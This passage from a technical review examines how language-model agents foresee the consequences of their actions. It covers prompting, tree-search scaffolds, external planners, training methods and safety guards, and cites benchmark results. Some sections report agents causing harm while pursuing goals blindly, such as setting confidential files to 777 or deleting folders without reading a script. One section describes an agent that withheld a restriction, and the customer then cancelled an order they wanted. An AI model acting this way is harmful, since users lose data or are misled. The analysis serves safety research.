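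Two of the models also had their reasoning settings changed along with the prompt. GPT-5.4's reasoning effort went from low to high, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only with the foresight prompt. Latent failures fell by about 70% for these two models. For the other four, Lu and colleagues list no change of settings, and latent failures per plan fell by 16% to 26%.

That smaller range is the better estimate of the instruction's own effect. Stronger models may also respond better to the instruction, but this experiment can't separate the two explanations. DeepSeek V3.2 is the clearest success, since its error-free plans rose from 1% to 26% with no listed change in settings. Most of that gain came from a drop in immediate failures, from 4.88 to 1.66 per plan.

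Lu and colleagues report that the foresight prompt costs about 25 times less than an interactive ReAct agent, but they don't compare it with the baseline using the same number of tokens. Their significance test for GPT-5.4 gives a reduction of 0.58 latent failures per plan, whereas their main results imply 0.77. The reduction is large either way, but its exact size is uncertain.

### How much of the answer the prompt contains

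The hazard check in the foresight prompt gives three examples: touching unwashed fruit and then ready-to-eat food without washing hands, using one cutting board for raw protein and vegetables, and serving uncooked eggs. These closely match what the program checks for in the food at the end. The prompt also has the model check which appliances are on, which covers the remaining item in the final audit. Someone coaching a model for this particular test would probably choose much the same reminders.

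GPT-5.4 almost certainly already had the information that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board. The prompt therefore adds no new fact, but it does identify which facts are relevant. Stanovich would call this detection, and in the experiment the researchers did much of it for the model by giving it a list of relevant facts, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment would not have.

Lu and colleagues tested the two halves of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4:

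| Prompt | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Irreversible failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| State tracking only | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Hazard checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

State tracking alone cut immediate failures by 61%. The baseline prompt already contained the relevant rules and an instruction to "track state carefully", so the only new element was the explicit check before each step. This is the study's best evidence of elicitation, because the model could already apply the rules but did so much more often when it had to check every step.

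State tracking did not reduce latent failures, which stayed at about 1.1 per plan. That makes sense if the listed effects don't include contamination, because a model can perfectly track where the board is and what is on it without recording that the board is dirty.

Hazard checks alone halved latent failures, and adding state tracking reduced them further, from 0.55 to 0.34. State tracking reduced latent failures only when the model also had the hazard reminders. Forward projection would produce this pattern, because predicting harm from a dirty board requires both recognizing that a dirty board is a hazard and tracking whether this one is dirty. But nearly all of the further reduction was in reversible failures, such as a stove left on. Irreversible failures, which are the most important for an agent to foresee, fell only from 0.32 to 0.30.

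The effort settings also differed, and Lu and colleagues list them only for the baseline and the full prompt, so some of the drop from 0.55 to 0.34 may come from higher reasoning effort. The effect of the hazard checks is more certain. They halved latent failures compared with the baseline if both partial prompts ran at low effort, or compared with state tracking alone if both ran at high effort.

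One pair of plans shows how hard it is to tell projection from rule-following. In the baseline plan, GPT-5.4 has the robot handle raw bacon and then touch bread with unwashed hands. With the foresight prompt, the robot handles the bread and parmesan before the bacon. The model could have predicted that the bacon would dirty the robot's hands, or it could have followed the ordinary kitchen rule of leaving raw meat until last. A better test would include hazards that the prompt doesn't mention, such as an allergen on a shared spoon.

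### Asking an agent to reflect without naming the hazard

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested more general prompts on computer-use agents, which operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard. Its 90 tasks measure blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible. In one task, the user wants to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, which lets everybody on the computer read and change them. In another, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. Agents often chose between the two scripts in the folder by name, without opening the file, and deleted everything.

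An agent could foresee the damage in the first case just by knowing what 777 means, and in the second by reading a short file. Yet across nine models, agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks on average. Even the lowest rate, for Claude Opus 4, was 63.3%.

The researchers then tried one prompt that asked agents to consider safety, feasibility and context, and another that asked them to pause and reflect before acting. Both reduced the problem but left a substantial risk. These prompts are closer to pure elicitation than the one in SIMMER because they don't name a particular hazard. Some agents also acted against their own reasoning, which better prediction would not fix. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better.

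### Why feedback after each step didn't help

With ReAct, GPT-5.4 observed the kitchen after every action instead of writing the entire plan in advance. This reduced its immediate failures from the baseline's 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98, and only 10% of its plans were free of failures. Inner Monologue, ReAct's forerunner, had similar results, with 1.91 latent failures per plan.

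The feedback reveals only immediate failures. If the robot slices lettuce on a dirty board, the action succeeds, and the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. Lu and colleagues add that replanning leads to extra actions, each of which could introduce a hidden hazard.

The figures suggest a further cause. Of the 0.87 additional latent failures per plan, about 0.66 were reversible, the category that includes appliances left on. An agent that chooses one action at a time over a long cooking session may forget the stove more easily than one that writes the plan in a single piece. Either way, success messages are poor evidence that a plan is safe. (Lu and colleagues also tried a tree search and an external planner, neither of which produced a usable plan.)

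### Criticising a finished plan

Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and corrects its own draft, did about as well as the foresight prompt on latent failures. With Self-Refine, 14% of GPT-5.4's plans and 16% of Claude Opus 4.6's contained a latent failure, compared with 17% and 20% with the foresight prompt. Claude also had slightly fewer latent failures per plan with Self-Refine, 0.26 compared with 0.30. With 100 plans per condition, these differences could easily be due to chance.

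Lu and colleagues describe foresight as much the better method, which is true of immediate failures. GPT-5.4 had 1.22 immediate failures per plan after Self-Refine's self-criticism and 0.47 with the foresight prompt. But the two methods prevented latent failures about equally well. Their procedures are quite different, but they give similar reminders, as the checklist in Self-Refine's second pass also mentions washing hands after touching raw protein, washing vegetables and turning off the stove. This again suggests that the reminders matter more than the step-by-step simulation for preventing latent failures.

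Self-criticism didn't help the weaker models much, and Gemini 3 Flash's latent failures per plan rose from 0.50 to 0.74. A model that can't recognise a mistake while planning may not recognise it on a second reading either.

That was also the main finding of earlier work on planning puzzles. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that language models acting as critics approved many invalid plans. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had more success with a stricter procedure:

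1. The model writes a plan.
2. In a new request, the same model receives the rules and the plan. It goes through the actions in order, checks each one's preconditions and writes down the state that follows.
3. If the model judges the plan to be wrong, the plan and the criticism go into the next planning prompt, and the model tries again, up to ten times.

In the second step, the model simulates carrying out the finished plan. On Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. The small model Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld. When Gemini checked each plan five times and took a majority vote, it did almost as well as when a perfect validator replaced its own criticism.

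This is good evidence of elicitation because the model received no outside hints and no rules beyond those it had when planning. The comparison didn't hold compute equal, though, since the model could write many plans and critiques while the baseline wrote one plan. All the rules were also explicit, and a critique based only on the listed effects of SIMMER's actions would miss that the salad is contaminated.

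In *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, Kumar and Rana (2025) put the extra work at the beginning. They first prompt the model to list the relevant entities, the variables that can change, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the constraints, without proposing a solution. They then prompt it for a plan that uses only this description. The prompts don't name any hazards, so in principle the method would be a fair test of elicitation. In the kitchen example, success would depend on whether the model lists "board contaminated" as a variable. If it doesn't, the instruction to use only its own description might make the omission harder to correct.

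The evidence for Model-First Reasoning is weak. Kumar and Rana themselves chose the examples of scheduling, route planning and similar tasks and rated the answers, using scales such as low, medium and high. They rated constraint violations as "low" for their method and "medium" for an ordinary chain of thought, but didn't give counts. The idea is sensible and easy to try, but it needs an experiment with an independent checker.

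### From "think step by step" to reasoning models

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues introduced the instruction "Let's think step by step". Using it is called zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting because the prompt contains no worked examples. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the instruction improved results on many benchmarks, though often by less than a prompt written for the task did.

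The instruction could bring out simple state tracking. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4-Turbo descriptions of people who either flip a coin or leave it alone, and asked whether the coin was still heads up. Adding the instruction raised accuracy from 56%, close to guessing, to 96%. The model had to track a single fact through a given list of events.

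Prompting did little to improve planning, however, even in very easy tasks. The researchers put 3 to 20 blocks on a table and asked for them in a single stack in a stated order. "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4's success rate from 3.8% to only 5.0%. They also tried demonstrating forward projection with a prompt they call a progression proof, in which a worked example gives the state before each action, why the action is possible, and the state afterwards. Compared with examples without these notes, it made little difference to GPT-4 (6.1% to 6.9%) or GPT-4-Turbo (13.7% to 15.3%) and lowered Claude 3 Opus from 16.4% to 4.6%.

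Only much more specific prompts helped. A worked example of this kind of stacking raised GPT-4's score to 59.3%, but the benefit disappeared as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the form of the examples instead of learning a general procedure. This conclusion fits their results, but they tested only models from 2024 and earlier.

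Planning experiments by Corrêa and colleagues suggest that training has since achieved what these prompts could not. GPT-5 solved about ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1 with the same kind of prompt, and the researchers think the likely cause is GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

If a model already writes out its steps, telling it to do so adds little. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that detailed instructions may conflict with the way a reasoning-trained model tends to work. Its example compares solutions to a mathematics problem, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) likewise reports, second-hand, that chain-of-thought prompts made reasoning models worse at tasks from cognitive psychology.

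The same guide recommends telling models to "think hard", because some now decide how long to reason. Asked to count references, ChatGPT-5 once answered wrongly in less than five seconds, but in a new conversation it took about 400 seconds and got the right number. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why an instruction might still get more reasoning from a model that would otherwise answer too quickly, even if the model no longer needs to learn how to reason in steps. SIMMER's result for state tracking is similar, since the model had the rules and applied them more carefully when told to check.

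### When more reasoning makes agents worse

Making an agent think before every action can also do harm. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, gave customer-service agents a tool for writing private thoughts and made them use it before each step. These are the success rates on the two τ-bench scenarios:

| Model | Retail: without / with enforced thinking | Airline: without / with enforced thinking |
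|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1% / 59.7% | 43.3% / 35.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3% / 65.5% | 44.0% / 52.0% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% / 69.6% | 50.7% / 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0% / 63.5% | 50.0% / 49.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8% / 66.7% | 45.3% / 40.7% |

Across three scenarios, the third of which involved phone settings and messages, enforced thinking lowered the success rate in 10 of 15 comparisons. The researchers also added instructions modelled on System 1 and System 2 to prompt less or more thinking, but more thinking did not reliably improve the results.

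Their explanation is that agents can think about a problem privately without telling the customer what the customer needs to know. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order, but the system could cancel only entire orders. Without the thinking tool, GPT-4o explained this and the customer decided to keep the order. With the tool, GPT-4o only asked for a reason, and the customer confirmed the cancellation. The private thought printed in the paper doesn't mention the restriction either, so the agent may have failed to foresee the problem, not just failed to communicate it.

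Instructing the agent to tell customers about relevant facts, restrictions, options and consequences recovered much of the loss. Across both scenarios, GPT-4o with enforced thinking rose from 52.3% to 57.6%, almost the 57.8% it had achieved without the tool. DeepSeek-V3.1 recovered about 60% of its loss. Because the prompt asks about consequences in general terms and doesn't name the restriction on orders, it is better evidence that prompting can elicit projection than a list of hazards would be. But it mainly changes what the agent tells the customer, who may be the one to notice the problem.

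*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) reports that agents which overthink more solve fewer problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real bug reports, and that reasoning models overthink more than other models. The link between overthinking and failure is a correlation, and hard problems could cause both long deliberation and failure. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern across many studies. Accuracy first rises with the length of reasoning and then falls, and some agents make increasingly complicated plans without carrying them out.

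An agent that projects forward can treat its prediction as a substitute for checking. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that decided a source was inaccessible without trying to open it, or solved a problem by reasoning alone when they should have used a tool. In other cases, thinking first helped the agent follow complex instructions. If the database agent can read the current disk use with one command, it should do that before predicting anything.

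Yan and colleagues found that longer reasoning helps on some tasks but not others. They ran the same agent with a short reasoning allowance at every step, and again with a long one wherever the budget permitted. The agent scored higher with the long allowance on four of six tests, including programming (73.0% against 68.3%) and mathematics (95.0% against 91.8%). It scored 70.0% with both allowances on retail customer service, and slightly lower with the long one on one memory test. In the memory tests, each task had a budget of 8,192 reasoning tokens and a long allowance was 1,024, so eight long deliberations could use up the budget.

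An agent therefore has to choose which steps to think through carefully. *ARES* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to select the lowest reasoning effort needed to complete each step. This cut reasoning tokens by up to 52.7% compared with constant high effort, with very little loss of success. But step completion is the wrong criterion for latent failures. "Lock database" is a simple command that always works, so a system trained this way could learn to barely reason about the one decision that the agent can't undo. Yan and colleagues instead train their controller on the result of the finished task, so the full disk would count against the decision to lock without thinking.

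## Search, simulators and training as ways to add lookahead

Developers can prompt an agent to look ahead, but the model may skip that step. They can use a scaffold to enforce it, or train the model to predict future states in the hope that it will then look ahead without being prompted.

A scaffold that forces lookahead needs a way to propose actions, predict the states that follow and score those states. A short search program then chooses which state to explore next. Designs differ mainly in whether the predicted states come from a language model, the real environment or a formal description of the world.

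### Branching over partial solutions

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used it to test a scaffold that keeps several partial solutions open. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, it works like this:

1. The program asks the model for possible first steps. One of them is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
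2. It asks the model whether each set of remaining numbers can still make 24. The model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times for each set.
3. The program keeps the five best sets and asks for the next step from each.
4. After three steps, the model writes out the full solution, for example (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

On 100 fairly hard games in May 2023, GPT-4 solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with this search. About 60% of the ordinary chains failed at the first step. When the program kept only one set at each step, GPT-4 still solved 45%. More than half of the gain therefore came from comparing candidates before choosing one, and the rest came from keeping more than one set.

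The model does all the reasoning here, including the arithmetic and the ratings, while the scaffold only ensures that it considers and rates several options. GPT-3.5 solved just 19% of the games with the same scaffold.

A wrong rating can make the program discard the only solution. In small crosswords, the program abandoned a branch whenever GPT-4 rated a remaining clue impossible to fill, and GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct answers because it failed to recognize a rare word such as "agend". When Yao and colleagues switched this pruning off, the search found correct solutions to three puzzles it had missed before. But the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%, so pruning still helped overall.

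In the Game of 24, the state is the set of remaining numbers, which any model that can do arithmetic can update. But an action such as "lock the database" doesn't describe its effect on disk use, so an agent has to predict that separately.

### One round of tree search by hand

Reasoning via Planning (RAP) adds a prediction of each action's result (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023, *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*). It uses one kind of prompt to have a language model propose actions and another to have the same model describe the state after an action. A program uses the answers to run Monte Carlo tree search, which FLARE also uses.

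Suppose the database agent has taken its snapshot, so the disk is at 90 GB. It can lock the database now or move the old backup offsite first. The goal has three conditions: a new snapshot exists, the database is locked, and it is in the new format. In this simplified version, each imagined run's score is the share of conditions that hold at the end, and Q is an action's average score, as in FLARE.

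After four imagined runs, the program has these records:

| First action | Runs | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Lock database | 3 | 0.67 |
| Move old backup | 1 | 0.33 |

Locking scores 0.67 because the database ends up locked but unconverted, which meets two conditions. The single run that moved the backup wasted its remaining steps and ended with only the snapshot. The fifth run goes as follows:

1. **Selection.** The program picks the action with the highest Q + w√(ln N / n), where N is the number of runs so far, n is the number that began with that action, and w is a weight, here 1. Locking gets 0.67 + √(1.39/3) = 1.35, and moving the backup gets 0.33 + √(1.39/1) = 1.51. The program picks the backup because it has tried that action only once.
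2. **Expansion.** In the predicted state, the disk is at 70 GB and the database is unlocked. The model proposes locking the database or taking another snapshot, and predicts 70 GB for the first and 90 GB for the second.
3. **Simulation.** The program continues from the locked database, which meets more of the goal. The model proposes the conversion and predicts 95 GB and a converted database. All three conditions hold, so the run scores 1.
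4. **Back-propagation.** The program passes this score to every action on the path. Moving the backup now has two runs and a Q of (0.33 + 1)/2 = 0.67.

In the next round, the formula gives 1.40 for locking and 1.56 for moving the backup, so the search stays on the better branch. When the rounds run out, the program can return the best path it has found.

In their Blocksworld experiments, Hao and colleagues left part of the work to ordinary code. Software listed the legal actions in each state, the model predicted which facts an action would change, and the software updated the state. The columns show the smallest number of actions that solves the task:

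| Method | 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of ten plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

A small model with RAP did better overall than GPT-4 without it, but the lead came almost entirely from the shorter tasks. RAP also had the list of legal actions, while the models without RAP had to avoid illegal moves themselves. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting states.

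RAP was still much less successful on longer plans. With the larger Llama 2 70B and ten rounds, it solved 74% of six-action tasks but only 9% of twelve-action tasks. On school mathematics, RAP's best single answer was correct 48.6% of the time, while a majority vote over ten ordinary chains of thought was correct 46.8% of the time, so much of the benefit of search can come from making more attempts.

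### When the world model is wrong

Suppose the model's estimate of the space needed for the conversion is 5 GB instead of 25. Locking straight away then gets a predicted 95 GB and a perfect score, so the search may return that plan, which actually leaves the database locked and unconverted. More rounds don't help if every run uses the same wrong estimate.

If prediction errors are random, a longer search can make the results worse. Suppose a search examines 20 bad plans, and errors give each one an independent 5% chance of looking successful. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Since the program selects plans that score well, it tends to pick the bad plans that these errors make look successful.

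The scores offer limited protection against wrong predictions. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes how RAP uses one model to propose steps, predict states and supply rewards. If that model lacks accurate information about how much space a conversion takes, it will predict the wrong result and then give it a high score.

### Imagined clicks and simulated tool calls

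WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to web pages. The model proposes a few actions, such as clicks, and describes in words how each would change the page. It can also simulate further steps. It then scores the predicted results, and the agent carries out the best action and repeats the process from the actual page that results.

After every click, the agent replaces the imagined page with the real one and starts again from there, which limits the damage from a bad prediction. The scaffold ensures that the agent predicts a result before each click, but the prediction can still be wrong. If the model doesn't foresee that a button places an order, the agent will find out only after placing it.

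WebDreamer did better than agents that react only to the current page. In a test environment, it was competitive with a tree search that tried out real clicks, and it was about four to five times as efficient.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), from Andy Zhou and colleagues in 2023, is a search of that kind. The agent takes an action, observes the actual result, then goes back to an earlier state to try something else. It needs no world model, so its search isn't affected by a world model's wrong predictions. But it does need an environment that can return to earlier states. LATS could search on a copy of the database server, but not on the live one, where the first lock would be permanent.

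A more recent system plans sequences of tool calls without carrying them out. Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRAL*, have one language model play three roles. As planner it proposes an action, as simulator it writes a plausible result, and as critic it rates how well the action serves the plan. Each new step gets the reward

R = α · R_base + (1 − α) · ρ

where R_base is a basic check of validity, ρ is the critic's rating and α is 0.5. With R_base = 1 and ρ = 0.2, for example, the step gets 0.6.

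SPIRAL simulates only one step at a time and does not play each new branch through to the end as RAP does. The search can build up a longer path over many rounds, but the warning about a distant dead end has to come from the critic. These are the overall accuracies on two sets of tool-use tasks:

| Model and method | Daily-life tools | Hugging Face tools |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain of thought | 94.9% | 92.5% |
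| Llama 3.3 70B, plain tree search | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SPIRAL without simulator | 92.9% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SPIRAL | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, chain of thought | 58.0% | 76.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, plain tree search | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, SPIRAL without simulator | 81.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, SPIRAL | 83.3% | 93.0% |

On the Hugging Face tasks, SPIRAL without its simulator did much worse than a simple chain of thought, so removing the simulator evidently disrupts the other parts. Zhang and colleagues take the drop of 28 or 38 points as proof that an agent needs a world model, but it overstates what simulation would add to an agent that already works. On the daily-life tasks, Llama 4 Maverick lost only about two points without the simulator, less than the variation between runs.

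Plain tree search did no better with 50 rounds than with 15, so the difference between it and SPIRAL comes from what guides the search rather than the number of rounds.

SPIRAL also scored higher than LATS on the daily-life tasks with Llama 4 Maverick, 83.6% against 67.4%. Each method attempted only the tasks on which a chain of thought had failed, and a working agent wouldn't know which tasks those were. None of the tested models was a reasoning model, so it is unclear how much SPIRAL would add to one that already explores alternatives in its own chain of thought.

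### Leaving the check or the plan to another program

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a different division of labour, called LLM-Modulo. The language model writes a complete plan, and external programs test it. If a test fails, the error goes into the next prompt and the model tries again. Bohnet and colleagues' self-critique uses a similar loop, but the language model does the testing itself.

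A sound validator such as VAL rejects every invalid plan, however badly the model plans, but the loop may end without a valid one. In an early experiment, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds but only about 10% when the actions and objects had disguised names.

LLM+P, from Bo Liu and colleagues in 2023, uses a classical planner for the search. A person writes the PDDL domain file, and the language model translates each task into PDDL. The planner finds a plan, which the model translates back into ordinary language. Hao and colleagues object that this restricts the method to narrow domains that somebody can formalise.

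The planner's guarantee doesn't cover the model's translation of the problem. If the model wrongly writes that the old backup is already offsite, the planner can return a plan that is correct for that description but not for the real server. LLM-Modulo has the same weakness, because that plan would also pass its validator. In both cases, an error in the description is easier to find than one in a chain of thought, since a person can read the file and compare it with the real server.

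Lu and colleagues ran two of these methods with GPT-5.4 on all 100 of SIMMER's cooking tasks, and both failed completely. Even with 50 rounds of search, RAP produced only two or three valid steps per task, when about 25 were needed. With just five options at each step, there would be 5²⁵, or about 300 million billion, possible sequences of 25 steps. Fifty rounds can find a valid one only if the scores strongly favor the right steps from the start.

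LLM+P failed at the planner stage on every task. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the translation into PDDL, which could not capture the kitchen's implicit constraints. Missing constraints can't fully explain the failure, because leaving one out normally makes a plan easier to find. A planner returns nothing when it can't read the files, runs out of time or memory, or finds that the goal is unreachable as described, and the published results don't show which of these happened.

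ProgPrompt, which has the model write its plan like a computer program, raised the share of plans without any failure from 13% to 19%, but it also raised latent failures per plan from 1.11 to 1.83. Code makes the order of actions explicit, but, as with Model-First Reasoning, the model still has to identify contamination as something to track.

### Writing down the intended state before acting

An agent can also keep explicit states without simulating anything. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), the agent plans a series of conditions instead of actions. For each stage up to the goal, it first writes a sentence describing how the world should look. At every step it chooses an action to make the next sentence true, and a separate call to the model checks the observation against that sentence.

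If the check fails, the agent tries another action for the same condition. After repeated failures, it rewrites the rest of the plan. A single action can satisfy several conditions. The model wrote seven conditions for boiling water in a simulated laboratory, a task that takes 36 actions in the reference solution.

For the database agent, a good series might be "the old backup is offsite", "the disk is at 70 GB", "the database is locked" and "the database is in the new format". The agent couldn't lock the database until an observation had confirmed that the disk was at 70 GB. This safeguard works only if the model generates the disk-space condition. If the series begins with "the database is locked", every check will succeed until the conversion fails.

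On ScienceWorld, the benchmark with the simulated laboratory, the method scored 59.2 on 30 tasks with GPT-4, compared with 47.9 for the best other method without training. On the long tasks the lead was larger, 50.4 against 34.8. On a travel-planning benchmark, 61.7% of its plans met every requirement, while no other method with the same model exceeded 15.0%. But the software removed options that broke the budget or other hard constraints before the model chose, so the filter may account for much of that gain.

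Jeong and colleagues also estimated that the ScienceWorld score would fall to 15.7 if every check passed automatically. The estimate relies on conversion factors they derived from the recorded runs, so it is only a rough guide to how much checking matters.

The checker is itself a language model, and its inaccurate checks caused most of the failures on ScienceWorld. In two tests where the agent had to combine facts from several documents, the checker's verdict that the goal was reached agreed with the correct answer in 79% and 60% of cases. A confirmed state is therefore much better evidence than an unchecked one, but it falls far short of the guarantee that a validator gives.

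### Training with a reward for the result

The most widely used way of improving planning is the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. In one common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 for a valid plan and 0 for an invalid one. The training then adjusts the model according to how each attempt compares with the others:

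Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight plans are valid, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each valid plan gets A = 1.73 and each invalid one gets −0.58, so training makes the reasoning behind the valid plans more likely. If all eight plans are invalid, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that training without worked examples could raise the score of one version of its R1 model on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's chains of thought also became much longer during training, although nobody had shown it how to reason at length.

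Rewarding correct answers reinforces whatever reasoning leads to them, which may be simulation, a memorised method or a good rule of thumb. It doesn't require the model to predict states. Training with a validator rewards any plan that obeys the stated rules, so it won't necessarily make a model better at noticing hazards the rules don't mention.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training adds new abilities. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had a single attempt, but fewer when each had enough attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. Mingjie Liu and colleagues responded the same year by training a model for longer on more varied tasks. It then solved some problems that the original model never solved in any attempt.

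The difference matters less in practice than in theory. A model that foresees the overflow in one attempt out of a hundred has the ability in some sense, but it will still lock the database nearly every time.

### Training on planning steps and next states

PDDL-Instruct, from Pulkit Verma and colleagues (2025), trains a model directly on the steps of a projection. The model first learns from correct and incorrect plans, with explanations of why each action is or isn't possible. It then writes plans as chains of state, action and next state. The plan validator VAL checks each chain, and the model trains further on the results. Telling the model exactly what was wrong worked better than telling it only that the plan had failed.

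With this training, Llama 3 8B, a small model, improved from 28% to 94% on Blocksworld and from 1% to 64% on the version with disguised names. The second result shows that the model learned something about checking preconditions that doesn't depend on familiar words, but the 30-point gap suggests that familiar words still help a lot. All the test domains had complete formal rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether this learning carries over to a server or a kitchen whose rules nobody has written down.

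Kai Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, trained agents without rewards or formal rules. They started with expert demonstrations. At each step, the agent also tried other actions and recorded what happened. In one version, the model learned to predict these results before it learned to imitate the expert. In the other, it learned from written comparisons between the expert's action and the alternatives.

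An agent trained only by imitation sees only what happens when everything goes well. It could watch a hundred correct database migrations and never see what happens when the database is locked too early. Both versions of early experience generally did better than imitation across eight environments and also improved results on tasks that differed from the training tasks. However, the agent needs a safe place to try bad actions, so for migrations a developer would have to provide a test server with a database that the agent can lock.

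Chu and colleagues similarly argue that, for world models in general, an agent's own experience improves predictions in the situations that matter for its decisions. They reserve their highest level of world modelling for systems that also revise their own model when its predictions keep failing.

Other projects reward or train prediction during reinforcement learning. VAGEN (Kangrui Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models that choose actions based on images. Before each action, the model must describe the current state and predict the next one, and it is rewarded for accuracy in both. Training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on five kinds of task from 0.21 to 0.82, above GPT-5's 0.75. Only the VAGEN model had been trained on these kinds of task, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model would predict better in a new environment.

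Dyna-Think (Xiao Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to operate a computer. The model is trained first on reasoning trimmed to the parts relevant to the chosen action, including the simulated result, and then on predictions about real outcomes. The trained agent performed about as well as the much larger DeepSeek R1 when both could make several attempts, and it generated about half as many tokens. One effective form of this training taught the model to criticise its predictions.

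These results make it likely that training can teach agents both to predict habitually and to predict better in familiar environments. The evidence that these gains transfer to unfamiliar environments is weaker. Yixia Li and colleagues' trained simulators, described earlier, were also useful only where their training data covered what the agent did.

### What lookahead costs

A tree search multiplies the number of calls to a model. Suppose that at each step, a search uses one call to propose four actions, then one call per action to predict its result and another to score it. That makes nine calls per step. If the search runs 20 rounds of five steps each, a single plan takes 900 calls, unless the program can reuse earlier results.

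Simulating only one step takes much less computation. SPIRAL needs about three calls per round, or up to 150 for its 50 rounds. Zhang and colleagues report that it used fewer tokens than voting over three or five chains of thought, but made more calls and took longer. Explicit intermediate states also add computation. In one web test, about 40% of the steps that Jeong and colleagues' agent confirmed had first failed at least one check, and each failure required another action and call.

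A classical planner or a few lines of arithmetic take almost no compute to run, but somebody has to describe the environment and keep the description up to date. Training requires most of the compute and effort up front, so it suits an agent that will do similar work thousands of times much better than one that faces a new system every week.

Scaffolds can also become unnecessary as models improve. In 2023, GPT-4 solved fewer than half of the six-action Blocksworld tasks in one attempt. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving tasks with hundreds of blocks, also in one attempt and without tools. Search also adds less when a model already does well. Yao and colleagues found that tree search raised GPT-4's score on school mathematics only from 86% to 90%. Developers should therefore test a current model without the scaffold before adding search.

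### Whether the ability was already there

Tree of Thoughts comes closest to elicitation, since the model produces every proposal and rating itself. The scaffold stores abandoned branches and returns to them. RAP also gets its predictions from the model, but in Blocksworld RAP supplied the list of legal actions, which is part of what a planner has to know.

In LLM+P, the planner does the lookahead, and the model only has to describe the problem correctly. LLM-Modulo divides the work between the model, which still has to come up with a valid plan, and the validator, which checks whether the plan is valid. Without the planner or validator, the agent is no better at looking ahead than it was before the program was added.

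Training that rewards results mostly strengthens reasoning the model already produces some of the time, but practice at predicting real outcomes can teach it new facts, such as how much space a particular conversion takes. Those facts can go out of date. If a new version of the conversion tool needs more space, an agent that learned the old figure may approve a plan that needs more space than the disk has. A simple calculator that reads the current documentation will catch the problem.

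## Whether forecasts of violations change what agents do

A correct forecast of 115 GB does nothing for the database if the agent ignores it, or if it responds by deleting the old backup. The share of violations that forecasts prevent is the product of two things:

share prevented = (share of coming violations that the forecasts catch) × (share of those warnings after which the agent does something safe)

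If the forecasts catch 60% of violations (their recall) and the agent responds well to half of those warnings, they prevent 30% of violations. A developer can try to raise the second figure by blocking risky actions outright, so that the agent has to choose a different action. But blocking can reduce violations even when the forecasts are wrong, because the agent does less. A drop in violations therefore means little unless we also know how many tasks the agent still finishes.

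### Guards that predict delayed harm

Chen and colleagues built SafePred for agents that operate a computer. In their main example, an agent upgrades a machine's Python version to get a project running. The upgrade works, but it breaks system services that depend on the old version. SafePred tries to prevent this kind of mistake as follows:

1. Before each action, a language model predicts the next screen and the action's longer-term effect on the task.
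2. The same model lists the written rules that the action would break, and SafePred converts the list into a risk score.
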